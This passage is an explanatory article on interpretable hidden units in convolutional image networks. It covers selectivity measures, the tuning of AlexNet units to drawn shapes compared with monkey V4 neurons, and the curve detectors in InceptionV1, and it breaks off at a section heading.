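# Interpretable hidden units in convolutional networks: curve detectors, shape tuning and object detectors

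## Hidden units, tuning and what it means to detect something

A convolutional neural network sorts images into categories by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which computes its output from the layer below. The layers between the input pixels and the output categories are called hidden layers, and their elements are called hidden units. Nobody assigned a meaning to the numbers these units produce, but some units respond to things a person can name. Researchers have reported units that respond to curves at one angle, to rounded outlines, to beds or to buses. Most units fit no such description. Researchers study single units to learn what each one responds to, why so many are hard to label, and whether a network's accuracy depends on the units with labels or on the others.

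### From image to class

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer consists of filters, which are small arrays of weights. The program lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products. The sum is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The program then shifts the filter by a fixed step and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. The resulting grid of activations is the filter's feature map. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes the network AlexNet layer by layer. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, which move four pixels at a time.

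The next step is rectification. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Zeros are therefore common. For one AlexNet unit that Gale and colleagues plotted, the activation was exactly zero for more than four in five images. After some layers, a pooling step shrinks the feature maps. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the exact position of a pattern matters less.

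Higher convolutional layers repeat these steps on the feature maps below them, so the part of the image that can affect a unit at one position, its receptive field, grows with depth. A three-by-three filter in the first layer covers a three-by-three patch of pixels. A second filter of that size, applied to the maps of the first, covers a five-by-five patch of the image, and pooling widens the patch further. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, then two fully connected hidden layers of 4,096 units each. Each unit in the fully connected layers has a weight for every value in the layer below, and these units are no longer arranged in a grid of positions. The output layer has 1,000 units, one per category, and the softmax function turns their values into probabilities.

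The word "unit" covers a single node in a fully connected layer and a whole filter in a convolutional one. For example, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) treat an entire feature map as one unit in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. Many papers use "neuron" for both.

Four networks recur in this research. AlexNet (2012) became famous for classifying photographs well. VGG-16 (2014) is deeper, with sixteen layers of weights and small filters throughout. GoogLeNet (2014), also called InceptionV1, runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs. ResNet (2015) adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. ResNet-50 is its 50-layer version. Most of the training images come from two collections of photographs, ImageNet and Places. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million pictures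 in 1,000 categories, mostly objects and animals. Places contains scenes such as kitchens, bedrooms and forests, and its Places-365 version has 365 scene categories.

Training starts from random weights. An algorithm compares the output probabilities with the correct categories, works out how a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes, repeating the process many thousands of times. The labels fix the meaning of every output unit, so the unit for tiger sharks should be near 1 for pictures of tiger sharks and near 0 for the rest. The labels don't specify what the hidden units should detect, so these units end up with whatever weights improve the output, whether or not a person could name the patterns they respond to.

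There is some reason to doubt that single units are the right thing to study. If layers only took weighted sums, one could mix a layer's units together, undo the mixing in the next layer's weights, and leave every output unchanged. ReLU removes most of that freedom because it acts on each unit separately. This gives some reason to study single units, but it does not guarantee that a unit detects something we can name. A layer may also store more features than it has units, as overlapping combinations of units (superposition). Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) acknowledged the scepticism in *Thread: Circuits* but still proposed to study InceptionV1 unit by unit. They judged that the network, with around 10,000 units, was still small enough for a group to attempt this.

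### One cell at a time

The practice comes from the physiology of vision. *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) reported on individual neurons in cats' brains. Robertson (2009), in *A celebration of the 50th anniversary*, credits this work with revolutionising the understanding of visual processing and with earning Hubel and Wiesel their 1981 Nobel Prize. In a larger study, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) lowered electrodes into the visual cortex of forty anaesthetised cats, shone patterns of light on a screen in front of them, and noted which patterns made a cell fire.

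Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple". In these cells, a straight boundary separated a region where light raised the firing rate from one where light suppressed it, so the best stimulus was a bar or an edge at one angle. Turning a bar by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response sharply or abolished it. The other 70 cells were "complex". One did not respond to round spots of any size but did respond to a horizontal slit of light, and the slit's exact position within the receptive field was not critical. Gale and colleagues compare a convolutional filter, repeated across the image, to a set of simple cells, and max pooling to a complex cell. Hubel and Wiesel discovered the response to the horizontal slit by trial and error with many shapes. Experimenters who study networks also learn only about the stimuli they thought to try.

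Plotting a cell's response against the angle of the bar gives a tuning curve. Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, call a neuron tuned if its response peaks at one value, or a narrow range of values, of a stimulus property and declines steadily on either side. The property can be anything an experimenter can vary by degrees, such as the pitch of a sound or the direction of a movement.

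*Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) recounts Horace Barlow's proposal that a small number of specialised cells together represent a percept. Barlow made the proposal in a 1972 article subtitled "A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology". He called these cells "cardinal" cells, because cardinals rank below a pope and there are more of them. He was arguing against the more extreme idea of the grandmother cell, a neuron that fires only for one complex and meaningful thing, such as one's own grandmother. The name goes back to a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969, in which a surgeon removes all the cells in a man's brain that respond to his mother, and the man can no longer conceive of her. Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same kind of cell in 1967.

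At the other extreme, in a distributed code, no single cell stands for the grandmother. One cell responds to wrinkles and another to white hair, and only the pattern of activity across the group identifies her. Gross and his colleagues found neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively to faces or hands, which others took as evidence for grandmother cells. But even the most selective face cells usually fired, if more weakly, for a variety of faces, which fits a specialised group better than a cell for one individual. Roy (2013) nevertheless argues in *An extension of the localist representation theory* that the brain uses grandmother cells widely. Roy elsewhere quotes Barlow as claiming that they exist, a view that Plaut, McClelland and Quian Quiroga vigorously oppose.

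Psychologists extended the argument to artificial networks, using the term "localist codes". Gale and colleagues call a unit localist for a category if every member of the category activates it more than any non-member does. Bowers and others had found such units in small recurrent networks. The output layer of an image classifier is meant to approach this standard because it is trained on category labels, but whether hidden units do so is an open question.

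### Response, selectivity and use

"This unit detects buses" can mean three separate things: that the unit responds to buses, that it responds to little else, and that the network uses it to deal with buses. Papers often conflate them.

Showing that a unit responds to buses is easiest, since it takes only pictures of buses and the unit's activations on them. Showing that it is selective for buses also requires pictures without buses, which are so much more common that even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct responses. Neither test shows that later layers depend on the unit. A unit might respond only to buses but have weights close to zero in the next layer, so deleting it would change almost nothing. Conversely, a network may depend on a unit that responds to both buses and trains, because other units separate the two.

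Physiologists faced this problem first. Parker and Newsome write that selectivity does not by itself establish that a neuron has a specific role in perception, and they list seven criteria for such a role. Among these, the cells' firing must differ between the stimuli reliably enough to account for the precision of the subject's answers, interfering with the firing must change what the subject perceives, and removing the cells must cause at least a slight deficit. Another criterion is that random fluctuations in a cell's firing should predict the subject's answer from one trial to the next. This has no counterpart in an ordinary trained network, which normally gives identical activations each time it receives the same image.

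The remaining tests are far easier to run on networks than on brains, because an experimenter can record every unit's activation for every training image and switch off any unit. But if removing a unit does no harm, that is only weak evidence that the network didn't use it. Gross points out that a brain might have many grandmother cells for the same person, so losing one or two would leave the percept intact. A network with duplicate units would likewise still work after losing one of them.

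There is no agreed standard for how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector". Gale and colleagues call this a question of terminology and describe a range of answers. The strictest standard requires a detector to separate its category from everything else without error. A milder one requires that, at some activation threshold, the unit detects more members of the category than it misses and has more hits than false alarms. Researchers who report object detectors have generally accepted a weaker standard than either.

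### The class selectivity index

A widely used measure of selectivity is the class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from similar indices in neuroscience. For a convolutional unit, one first averages the activation over all positions in the feature map, which gives one number per image, and then averages those numbers over all the images of each class. Let μ_max be the mean for the class with the highest mean, and μ_rest the mean over all the other classes. Then

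index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit with a mean response of 10 to its best class and 2 to the rest scores (10 − 2) / (10 + 2) = 8/12, or about 0.67. A unit with equal means for all classes scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. The score depends only on the ratio of the two means, so 0.67 always means that the mean response to the best class is five times the mean response to the rest, while 0.5 means three times and 0.9 means nineteen times. The score stays between 0 and 1 because activations after a ReLU are never negative, a condition that *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) states when it applies the index to ResNet-50.

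Because the index compares averages, it does not measure how much a unit's activations for its best class overlap with those for other classes. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, and one unit gives 10 for every image of its best class and 2 for every other image. A threshold of 5 separates the two groups perfectly. A second unit gives 100 for one image in ten of its best class, 100 for one image in fifty of every other class, and zero for everything else. Its means are also 10 and 2, so both units have an index of 0.67. But of the images that activate the second unit, 100 come from its best class and 19,980 from other classes.

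Gale and colleagues made up even clearer hypothetical cases, with ten classes of 100 images each. A unit that responded to only one image scored 1.0, as did a unit that responded strongly to every image in one class and to no others. A third unit responded strongly to all the images, but slightly more to every image in one class than to any image outside it. It scored 0.06, although a threshold on its response would pick out that class without error.

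A unit can have a high index for more than one class. When Gale and colleagues recomputed the index in AlexNet for each unit's second-best class, the average fell only from 0.491 to 0.464 in the last convolutional layer, and from 0.848 to 0.831 in the last hidden layer. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. This is to be expected with 1,000 classes, because a strong response to chainsaws is only one of the 999 values averaged to get the mean for "the rest". A high index is therefore poor evidence that a unit responds to few other classes.

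A low index can also be misleading. If a unit responds equally to half of 1,000 classes and not at all to the other half, its index is only about 0.33, even though its activation cleanly separates the two halves. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class scores low, and they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which also reflects information spread across many classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, repeat the caveat but keep the index, partly because it is differentiable, so training can raise or lower it.

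*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) also defines a "class selectivity index" that runs from 0 to 1, but computes it from the class labels of the images that activate a unit most. The paper links high values to localist codes and low values to distributed ones. Its index measures something different from the index of Morcos and colleagues, so values from the two are not directly comparable.

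All these measures concern classes, the categories in the training labels. A feature can be any property of the input, and most features cut across classes. Curves of one size and angle occur in wheels, cups, snakes and faces. A unit that responded only to such curves could therefore have similar mean responses for hundreds of classes and an index close to zero, even if its tuning curve for angle was as sharp as that of a simple cell. Conversely, Gale and colleagues found a unit with a high index for monarch butterflies and concluded that it responds to some unknown feature that is merely more frequent in those pictures. Morcos and colleagues suggest that their results may extend to features, since a class is a kind of abstract feature, but they did not test this. Testing it requires varying one property of the stimulus while holding the others constant, which a collection of photographs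 sorted by class does not allow.

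## Tests with drawn shapes: curvature tuning in AlexNet and in monkey visual cortex

With drawn shapes, an experimenter can change the angle or curvature of an outline while keeping its colour, texture and background the same. But even with a clear tuning curve, the experimenter cannot tell what a unit is for. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to work out the curvature of simple geometrical surfaces from shading, the gradual change from light to dark across a solid object. Although the task was not to find bars or edges, the units developed receptive fields much like those of the cortical neurons that physiologists commonly call edge or bar detectors. A physiologist who tested these units with bars of light would have called them bar detectors too, and missed their role in computing curvature.

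Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one cannot deduce a neuron's function from its receptive field without also knowing its "projective field", their term for its connections to neurons in later stages. In course notes from the year before, *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) gave a reason to doubt the usual account of real cells. The boundaries of objects take up little of an image, yet most cells in visual cortex respond best to oriented bars and edges. The same cells respond more weakly to texture and to gradual changes in light, and those responses might carry information too.

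### 362 shapes for 22,096 units

In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) tested the units of AlexNet as a physiologist tests neurons. They compared the units with neurons in V4, an area about midway along the pathway that processes form in the monkey visual cortex. Pasupathy and Connor had recorded from 109 V4 neurons in 2001 and found that many responded to a particular curve at a particular place on a shape's outline, such as a sharp point on the left.

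Pospisil and colleagues gave AlexNet the same stimuli, 362 images of 51 simple closed shapes at up to eight rotations each. The shapes were white on black, and the largest, a circle, was 32 pixels across in an image 227 pixels wide.

AlexNet has more than 1.5 million units, counting every position in every feature map. Pospisil and colleagues tested only the central position of each map and all the units in the fully connected layers, 22,096 units in total. This total includes the output layer. It is larger than the network's 10,568 separately learned filters and nodes because it counts a filter's output again after each further step, such as rectification or pooling.

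AlexNet was trained only on photographs, so white silhouettes might not have activated its units. In the convolutional layers, the range of responses to the shapes was similar to or wider than the range for photographs. From the first fully connected layer onwards, it was a third to a half as wide. Across all layers, 13% of units gave zero for every shape, and another 7% responded to just one shape at one rotation. Pospisil and colleagues excluded units whose response sparsity was outside the range found in V4 neurons.

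### The angular position and curvature model

To summarise what each unit responded to, Pospisil and colleagues used a model that Pasupathy and Connor had devised for V4. The angular position and curvature (APC) model describes an outline as a list of boundary elements, each with two numbers. The curvature c runs from −1 for a sharp concavity to +1 for a sharp convexity. The angular position a gives the direction of the element from the centre of the shape, with 0° to the right, 90° at the top and 180° to the left. The predicted response to shape i is

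R_i = k · max_j [ exp(−(c_ij − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a_ij − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ],

where j runs over the elements of the outline. Each exponential is a bell-shaped tuning curve. The first peaks at the curvature μ_c and has width σ_c, and the second peaks at the position μ_a and has width σ_a. The factor k sets the overall scale. Because the formula takes the maximum over elements, only the best-matching part of the outline counts, and the rest of the shape makes no difference.

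Unit 113 in the second convolutional layer (Conv2-113) is one of the best-fitted units. Its fitted values are μ_c = 1.0, σ_c = 0.39, μ_a = 135° and σ_a = 23°, which describe a sharp point at the upper left. Suppose a shape has a fairly sharp convexity (c = 0.7) at 150°, a very sharp one (c = 1.0) at 225° and a slight concavity (c = −0.2) at 135°. For the first element, the curvature term is exp(−0.3² / (2 × 0.39²)) = 0.74 and the position term is exp(−15² / (2 × 23²)) = 0.81, so their product is 0.60. The second element has the ideal curvature but lies 90° from the preferred position, so its product is below 0.001. The third has the ideal position but the wrong curvature, and its product is 0.009. The prediction is therefore 0.60k. If the shape turns 45° anticlockwise, the first element moves to 195° and the prediction falls to about 0.02k. (A figure legend in the paper gives σ_c as 0.53,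 which would raise the first prediction to 0.69k.)

To fit the model, Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values for each of the four tuning parameters, giving 65,536 combinations. For each unit, they kept the combination whose predictions had the highest correlation, r, with the unit's responses to the 362 shapes. For Conv2-113, r was 0.78, so the model accounts for about three fifths of the variance in its responses.

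### Keeping the same preference when the shape moves

A V4 neuron that responds best to points on the left of a shape generally does so wherever the shape lies within its receptive field. Convolution does not guarantee this for a single unit in a network. Each filter repeats across the image, so when a shape moves, another copy of the filter produces the old response, while the original unit stays where it is and receives different input.

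Pospisil and colleagues measured this translation invariance by shifting the whole set of shapes sideways in steps of two pixels. Let p_i be the list of a unit's responses to all the shapes at position i. Their measure is

TI = Σ Cov(p_i, p_j) / Σ SD(p_i) · SD(p_j),

where both sums run over all pairs of different positions, Cov is the covariance and SD the standard deviation. TI is 1 if the responses at every position follow the same pattern and differ only in strength, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

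With two positions, TI is the correlation between the two lists. With more, it gives less weight to positions where the unit barely responds. Suppose a unit's responses at two central positions each have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.9, while its responses at a third position, near the edge, have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated with either. The plain average of the three correlations is 0.3. TI is (0.9 × 100) / (100 + 10 + 10) = 0.75, which better reflects the unit's consistency where it responds strongly.

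For comparison, Pospisil and colleagues used data on 39 V4 neurons from a later study by El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy, who had tested each neuron with up to 56 shapes at three to five positions in its receptive field.

### AlexNet against V4

The median r was 0.48 for the V4 neurons and somewhat higher for each AlexNet layer from Conv2 upwards. This comparison favours the network, because a neuron's response to the same shape varies from one presentation to the next, unlike an AlexNet unit's. Pasupathy and Connor had typically presented each shape three to five times, so some random variation remained in the averaged responses and lowered their correlation with any model. When Pospisil and colleagues estimated this variation from the repeats and corrected for it, the V4 median rose above that of every layer. With or without the correction, the range of r in AlexNet covers most of the range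 in V4.

Two controls tested whether the fits were meaningful. In the first, Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes and fitted the model again. They report that r was above 0.07 for 99% of units before shuffling and below 0.07 for 99% afterwards. The 0.07 cut-off looks too low, because correlations between unrelated lists of 362 values have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so roughly one in ten would exceed 0.07 by chance, even without a search for the best fit. But shuffling lowered the whole distribution so sharply that the exact cut-off does not affect the conclusion that the model cannot fit just any set of responses.

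The second control was an AlexNet with random weights. About 14% of its units had r above 0.5, but none reached the upper range seen in the trained network or in V4. Training therefore produced the best fits. A moderate fit proves little, however, because at least one random unit in seven fitted the model better than the median V4 neuron did before the noise correction.

Training made a larger difference to invariance. In the trained network, TI rose steadily with depth, and only the four deepest layers, from Conv5 to the output layer FC8, had medians close to or above that of V4. This result held after allowing for noise that might have lowered the V4 values. In the random network, units in the fully connected layers very rarely reached the median TI of the same layers in the trained network. Both networks have the same architecture, including pooling, so the architecture alone does not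 make single units invariant.

### Two units with the same fit

Conv2-113 fits the APC model as well as almost any unit in the network, but it does not behave like a V4 neuron. Its TI is 0.70. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the overall strength of its responses was still 87% of the maximum, but it responded to different shapes, so the correlation with its responses at the centre was close to zero.

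The units' responses to photographs explain why. Pospisil and colleagues searched 50,000 ImageNet pictures for the patches that activated each unit most and least, and traced the responses back through the network to the pixels that produced them. Conv2-113 responded most to lines at one orientation and was most suppressed by texture running roughly at right angles to them. Drawn shapes with a sharp point at the upper left have long edges leading up to that point, at about the right orientation. The APC model could not represent a line that wasn't part of an outline, so its best description of the unit was a sharp point at the upper left. Other well-fitted Conv2 units responded as strongly to the lines and textures of a bedspread or a chair cushion as to the edge of an object.

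The unit closest to V4 on both measures was FC7-3591, in the second fully connected layer. Its r was 0.77 or 0.78 (the paper gives both values), and its TI was about 0.9. In the fitted model, it responds to a slight concavity near the top of a shape (μ_c = −0.1, μ_a = 112°), and the photographs that activated it most showed starfish and upright ears like a rabbit's. The best values that Pospisil and colleagues found in V4 were an r of 0.80 and a TI of 0.97, but these came from different neurons in different experiments, and no single neuron is known to have both.

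In the layers between, the photographs were more often consistent with a response to outlines. Conv5-144 responded most to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples, and a few units responded to whole circles. The fitted values can be misleading even in these layers. Conv3-156 responded most to the lower border of light objects, particularly dogs' paws, but its fitted σ_a is 171°, the largest value the search allowed. The model therefore predicts more than half the maximum response when the same curve is on the opposite side of the shape. The fit (r = 0.67) captures a preferred curvature but almost none of the preference for lower borders that is obvious in the photographs. Pospisil and colleagues drew no black shapes on white, which they assume would have revealed more units that respond to dark objects.

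### What the shapes leave out

Pospisil and colleagues took the ten most V4-like units in each layer and divided each unit's strongest response to any photograph by its strongest response to any shape. The ratio averaged about 2 in layers Conv2 to Conv4, 4 to 5 in the two fully connected hidden layers, and more than 8 in the output layer. Only two of these units, both in Conv4, responded more to a shape than to any photograph, and for both, that shape was the large white circle.

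The output layer helps to interpret these ratios, because each of its units is trained to signal a known category. The ten output units that most resembled V4 neurons included those for red wolf, kit fox and impala, which responded to shapes with upward points, and those for ping-pong ball, golf ball and bathing cap, which responded to rounded tops. A unit trained to signal red wolves can thus have orderly shape tuning without being a detector of pointed outlines. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that outline is one of several properties, along with colour and texture, that drive units in the deepest layers. The output units therefore illustrate the problem that Lehky and Sejnowski described, that a unit's tuning may not reveal its task.

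A good fit therefore supports only the claim that, over these 362 silhouettes, a unit's response follows the curvature of one part of the outline. A high TI extends the claim to other positions. This rules out many alternatives and is more than a class selectivity index can show. It does not establish that outline curvature drives the unit in photographs, where Conv2-113 responds to lines and textures. It also does not show that later layers use the unit to represent shape, since Pospisil and colleagues did not remove any units or follow their outgoing weights. Similarly, a monkey V4 neuron that seems to encode curvature might also be selective for the colour or texture of objects that matter to the animal, and Pospisil and colleagues say that only longer recordings with richer stimuli could settle this. The shapes also turn in steps of 45°, which is coarse compared with later tests that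 showed synthetic curves to InceptionV1.

Pospisil and colleagues also asked whether AlexNet's units could predict the V4 neurons' responses directly. For each of the 109 neurons, they used four fifths of the shapes to choose the best of the 22,096 units and, separately, the best APC fit, then tested both on the remaining fifth. They repeated this 50 times with different splits. The APC model did better for 56 neurons and an AlexNet unit for 53. Only 21 of the differences were statistically significant, and these divided 11 to 10. The two methods also largely predicted the same part of the neurons' responses. After subtracting what the APC model explained, the best AlexNet unit had a median correlation of only 0.29 with what remained.

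AlexNet has about 61 million weights and performs only as well as the five-parameter APC model, but the two start from different information. Someone must measure the curvature and position of each part of a shape's outline before the APC model can be applied, so it cannot make a prediction for a photograph. An AlexNet unit takes pixels as input, and nobody adjusted its weights to match a neuron.

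### From single units to whole layers

Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018), in *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used drawn shapes to compare convolutional networks with the monkey's inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a later stage of the visual system that receives much of its input from V4. Their 64 shapes included regular figures with at least one axis of symmetry and irregular ones with curved or straight sides. Kayaert and colleagues had already recorded the responses of 119 IT neurons to the same shapes.

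Kalfas and colleagues compared whole populations rather than matching individual units to neurons. For every pair of shapes, they calculated how differently the 119 neurons responded, and did the same for all the units in each layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They then correlated the neurons' differences with those of each layer. In the VGG networks, the correlation peaked at about 0.6 in the deepest convolutional layers and dropped in the fully connected ones. The decline was weaker in AlexNet. Networks with random weights had about the same correlations as trained ones in the early layers, but reached only about 0.4 where the trained networks peaked. Human judgements of which shapes looked alike matched the last layers best.

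These results agree with Pospisil and colleagues' finding that training on photographs produces responses to silhouettes that resemble those in monkey cortex, but they provide little information about single units. A random tenth of the units in AlexNet's best layer, 315 of them, gave nearly the same correlation as the whole layer, so the similarity does not depend on a few special units. It would not even require units with recognisable tuning, because one of the two measures of difference was Euclidean distance, which stays the same when the axes of the space are rotated. Such a rotation turns every unit into a mixture of the others, so a layer with clear shape tuning in each unit would get the same score on this measure as a layer with the same information mixed across its units.

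### Later evidence on V4

Work since 2023 has cast doubt on the APC model as a description of V4, and therefore on the standard that Pospisil and colleagues used. In *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) fitted a new model to Pasupathy and Connor's recordings of the same 109 neurons. The model first measures eight types of curvature (four degrees of sharpness, each convex or concave) in nine regions of the receptive field. It then learns 72 weights for each neuron, one for each combination of curvature type and region. The weights can be positive or negative, and a penalty on large weights sets many of them to zero.

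Mehrani and Tsotsos fitted each neuron on 60% of the shapes. The median correlation was 0.71 on those shapes and 0.60 on the rest, compared with 0.48 for the APC model fitted to the full set. When they allowed only positive weights, the medians fell to 0.62 and 0.52. Most of the fitted neurons combined parts of the outline that lay at least three quarters of the receptive field's diameter apart, with some parts raising the response and others lowering it. The APC model cannot represent either effect because it uses only the best-matching element and never predicts suppression. Pasupathy and Connor had tried giving the model a second peak that could be negative, but this raised the correlation by only 0.07 on average.

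In the same comparison, AlexNet's units did worse than most models of V4, though not worse than the basic APC model, and Mehrani and Tsotsos call them a poor fit. The comparison is uneven because their model learned its 72 weights from each neuron's responses, whereas the AlexNet result comes from choosing a ready-made unit. But it still weakens the case for treating individual AlexNet units as stand-ins for V4 neurons. If V4 neurons combine several parts of an outline, a unit with a high r matches only a simplified version of them.

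*Representation of Natural Contours by a Neural Population in Monkey V4* (2024) retains the older, simpler view that a V4 neuron responds to a matching part of an outline whatever the rest looks like. This view is hard to reconcile with the inhibition that Mehrani and Tsotsos report. The paper also extends the measurement of curvature to contours from natural images by fitting circles to short stretches of the contour and taking the inverse of the radius.

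Experiments with richer images support the suspicion that silhouettes reveal only part of what a V4 neuron responds to. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that the images that make V4 neurons fire most contain curved contours, but also textured surfaces, particular combinations of colours and patterns like eyes or branches. Leaving aside neurons that rarely fire, the images that produce the least firing are just as coherent, but have a different arrangement of contours or a contrasting texture. This resembles the behaviour of Conv2-113, which has one preferred orientation and is suppressed by another. According to an earlier version of the paper, the researchers found the V4 neurons' most and least effective images both by synthesising them and by searching 1.2 million ImageNet pictures.

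The finding that training matters has held up better. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024) used 23 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on the same images but each for a different task, to predict how 202 V4 neurons responded to photographs. The networks trained to classify scenes and objects did best, with average correlations of 0.412 and 0.409. Networks trained to find edges or key points in the flat image did no better than one with random weights. V4's sensitivity to curves and solid shapes could therefore be a by-product of recognising things, much as bar-like receptive fields were a by-product of measuring curvature in Lehky and Sejnowski's network. Even the best network explained only about an eighth of the variation that a perfect model could have explained. Cadena and colleagues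 also predicted each neuron from a weighted combination of many units, so a network could predict a neuron well even if none of its units behaved like that neuron.

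## Curve detectors in InceptionV1, tested by stimuli and by weights

Cammarata and colleagues studied far fewer units than Pospisil and colleagues but tested them far more thoroughly. Their 2020 study covers ten units in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b (3b for short), and a sequel explains how the weights produce the responses. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call the ten units curve detectors and say they respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels.

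Most researchers accept that first-layer filters detect edges, but many doubt that later units detect ears or cars. Curve detectors lie between these two cases, which made them a good test case. Curves are also easy to draw, and layer 3b is shallow enough for a researcher to trace a unit's connections back to the pixels. Finding curves in photographs is still hard, and classical computer vision has no fully satisfactory method for it.

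Showing that a strong activation reliably goes with a curve is fairly easy. Cammarata and colleagues set out to support four more contentious claims:

- Causality: the curve itself raises the activation, rather than something that tends to accompany curves.
- Generality: the unit responds to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the unit has no meaningful second function, so it is not polysemantic.
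- Family: the units respond to the same shape at different angles, and together they cover the full circle.

### Synthesised images and photographs

The first evidence that curves cause these units to activate comes from activation maximisation, in which a program adjusts an image's pixels step by step to raise one unit's activation. The resulting images always showed curves. Cammarata and colleagues then added a diversity term, which rewards the program for producing images that differ from one another. If a unit responded about equally to curves and to something else, such as fur, the images should have shown both, but they still showed curves. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so Olah and colleagues call the link causal. However, these images show only what activates a unit very strongly, and the unit could respond weakly to something quite different.

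Cammarata and colleagues therefore looked at photographs across the whole range of activations, concentrating on unit 379 in layer 3b (3b:379). They used its value before the ReLU, because the ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The average was about −200, and only 11% of values were positive. The highest values came from curves like the one in the synthesised image, and weakly positive values came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Near zero, the images mostly contained straight lines or no arcs, along with some curves about 45° off. The lowest values came from curves turned further than that, so curves at the wrong angle suppress the unit more strongly than images without curves do.

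Many of the photographs with the highest activations showed clocks, so 3b:379 might have been a clock detector. To find out which part of a photograph was responsible, Cammarata and colleagues traced the activation back to the previous layer, 3a. Before the ReLU, a unit's value is

z = b + Σ w_i · a_i,

where a_i is the activation of one unit in layer 3a at one position, w_i is the weight connecting it to 3b:379, and b is a constant. Each product w_i · a_i is that unit's contribution to the total. Cammarata and colleagues then synthesised an image to activate the 3a units in proportion to their contributions, and laid it over the photograph. These overlays traced the curves in the photographs, which is good evidence against the clock hypothesis.

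The formula is only approximate for curve detectors. Olah and colleagues explain that these units belong to branches of InceptionV1 in which 1×1 filters first condense the previous layer into fewer feature maps, which larger filters then process. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives a single weight for each connection but ignores the ReLU between them. The contributions are therefore estimates, and an error could go unnoticed in a photograph where that ReLU removes large negative values.

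### Weak activations and the purity claim

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations of 3b:379. He labelled an image a curve if it contained a curve that extended across most of the width at roughly the angle of the unit's synthesised image. The other labels were imperfect curves, which had at least one clear defect, opposing curves, which were more than 45° off, and unrelated images, which had no curve. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and images labelled as curves had the highest activations.

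That clean separation depends partly on how Cammarata chose the images. He sampled the same number from each band of 100 on the activation scale, so strong activations were far more common in his sample than in the dataset, where the frequency of positive activations falls roughly exponentially with strength. Images that activate the unit weakly are so common that, even if few of them show curves, they can include more curves than all the images that activate it strongly. Suppose a million images have weak or zero activation and 1,000 have strong activation. If Cammarata labelled 1% of the first group and all of the second as curves, the first group would contain 10,000 labelled curves and the second only 1,000. Most curves would then seem to leave the unit almost inactive. His labels did produce this pattern, but labelling errors could account for some of it. Cammarata and colleagues therefore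 did not report what share of all curves the unit detects.

"Curve Detectors" weights each activation by its strength, on the grounds that a stronger activation has more effect on later layers. An activation of strength x that occurs with probability p(x) contributes x · p(x) to the unit's expected activation. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379.

If positive activations followed an exponential distribution exactly, those below the mean would make up 63% of cases but only 26% of the total activation. Those above three times the mean would make up 5% of cases and 20% of the total, and those in between would contribute more than half. The measure would therefore give little weight to the weakest activations, but it would not depend mainly on the strongest ones, where the labels are clearest.

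Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. When they overlaid the contributions from layer 3a, many images labelled as having no curve turned out to contain faint ones. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages after staring at hundreds of curves, and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. The team suggests the unit may be better than a person at finding curves in these images.

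This argument is partly circular, because the contributions come from earlier units that respond to lines and curves, through weights that favour a curved arrangement. If scattered edges in a patch of grass activated the unit, the overlay might well show a faint curve. The overlay would correctly show which edges activated the unit, but not whether a person should call them a curve. A second labeller would have helped, especially since Cammarata knew the hypothesis and defined the categories by the unit's synthesised image.

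The purity claim therefore holds in a limited form. Cammarata and colleagues found no second kind of image that strongly activates 3b:379, and concluded that any secondary function would have to be rare. Olah and colleagues also allowed for other stimuli that are rare or produce weaker activations. Neither study can rule out a weak response to something else, because there are so many weak activations and the images that produce them are so hard to label.

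### Turned photographs, drawn curves and drawn angles

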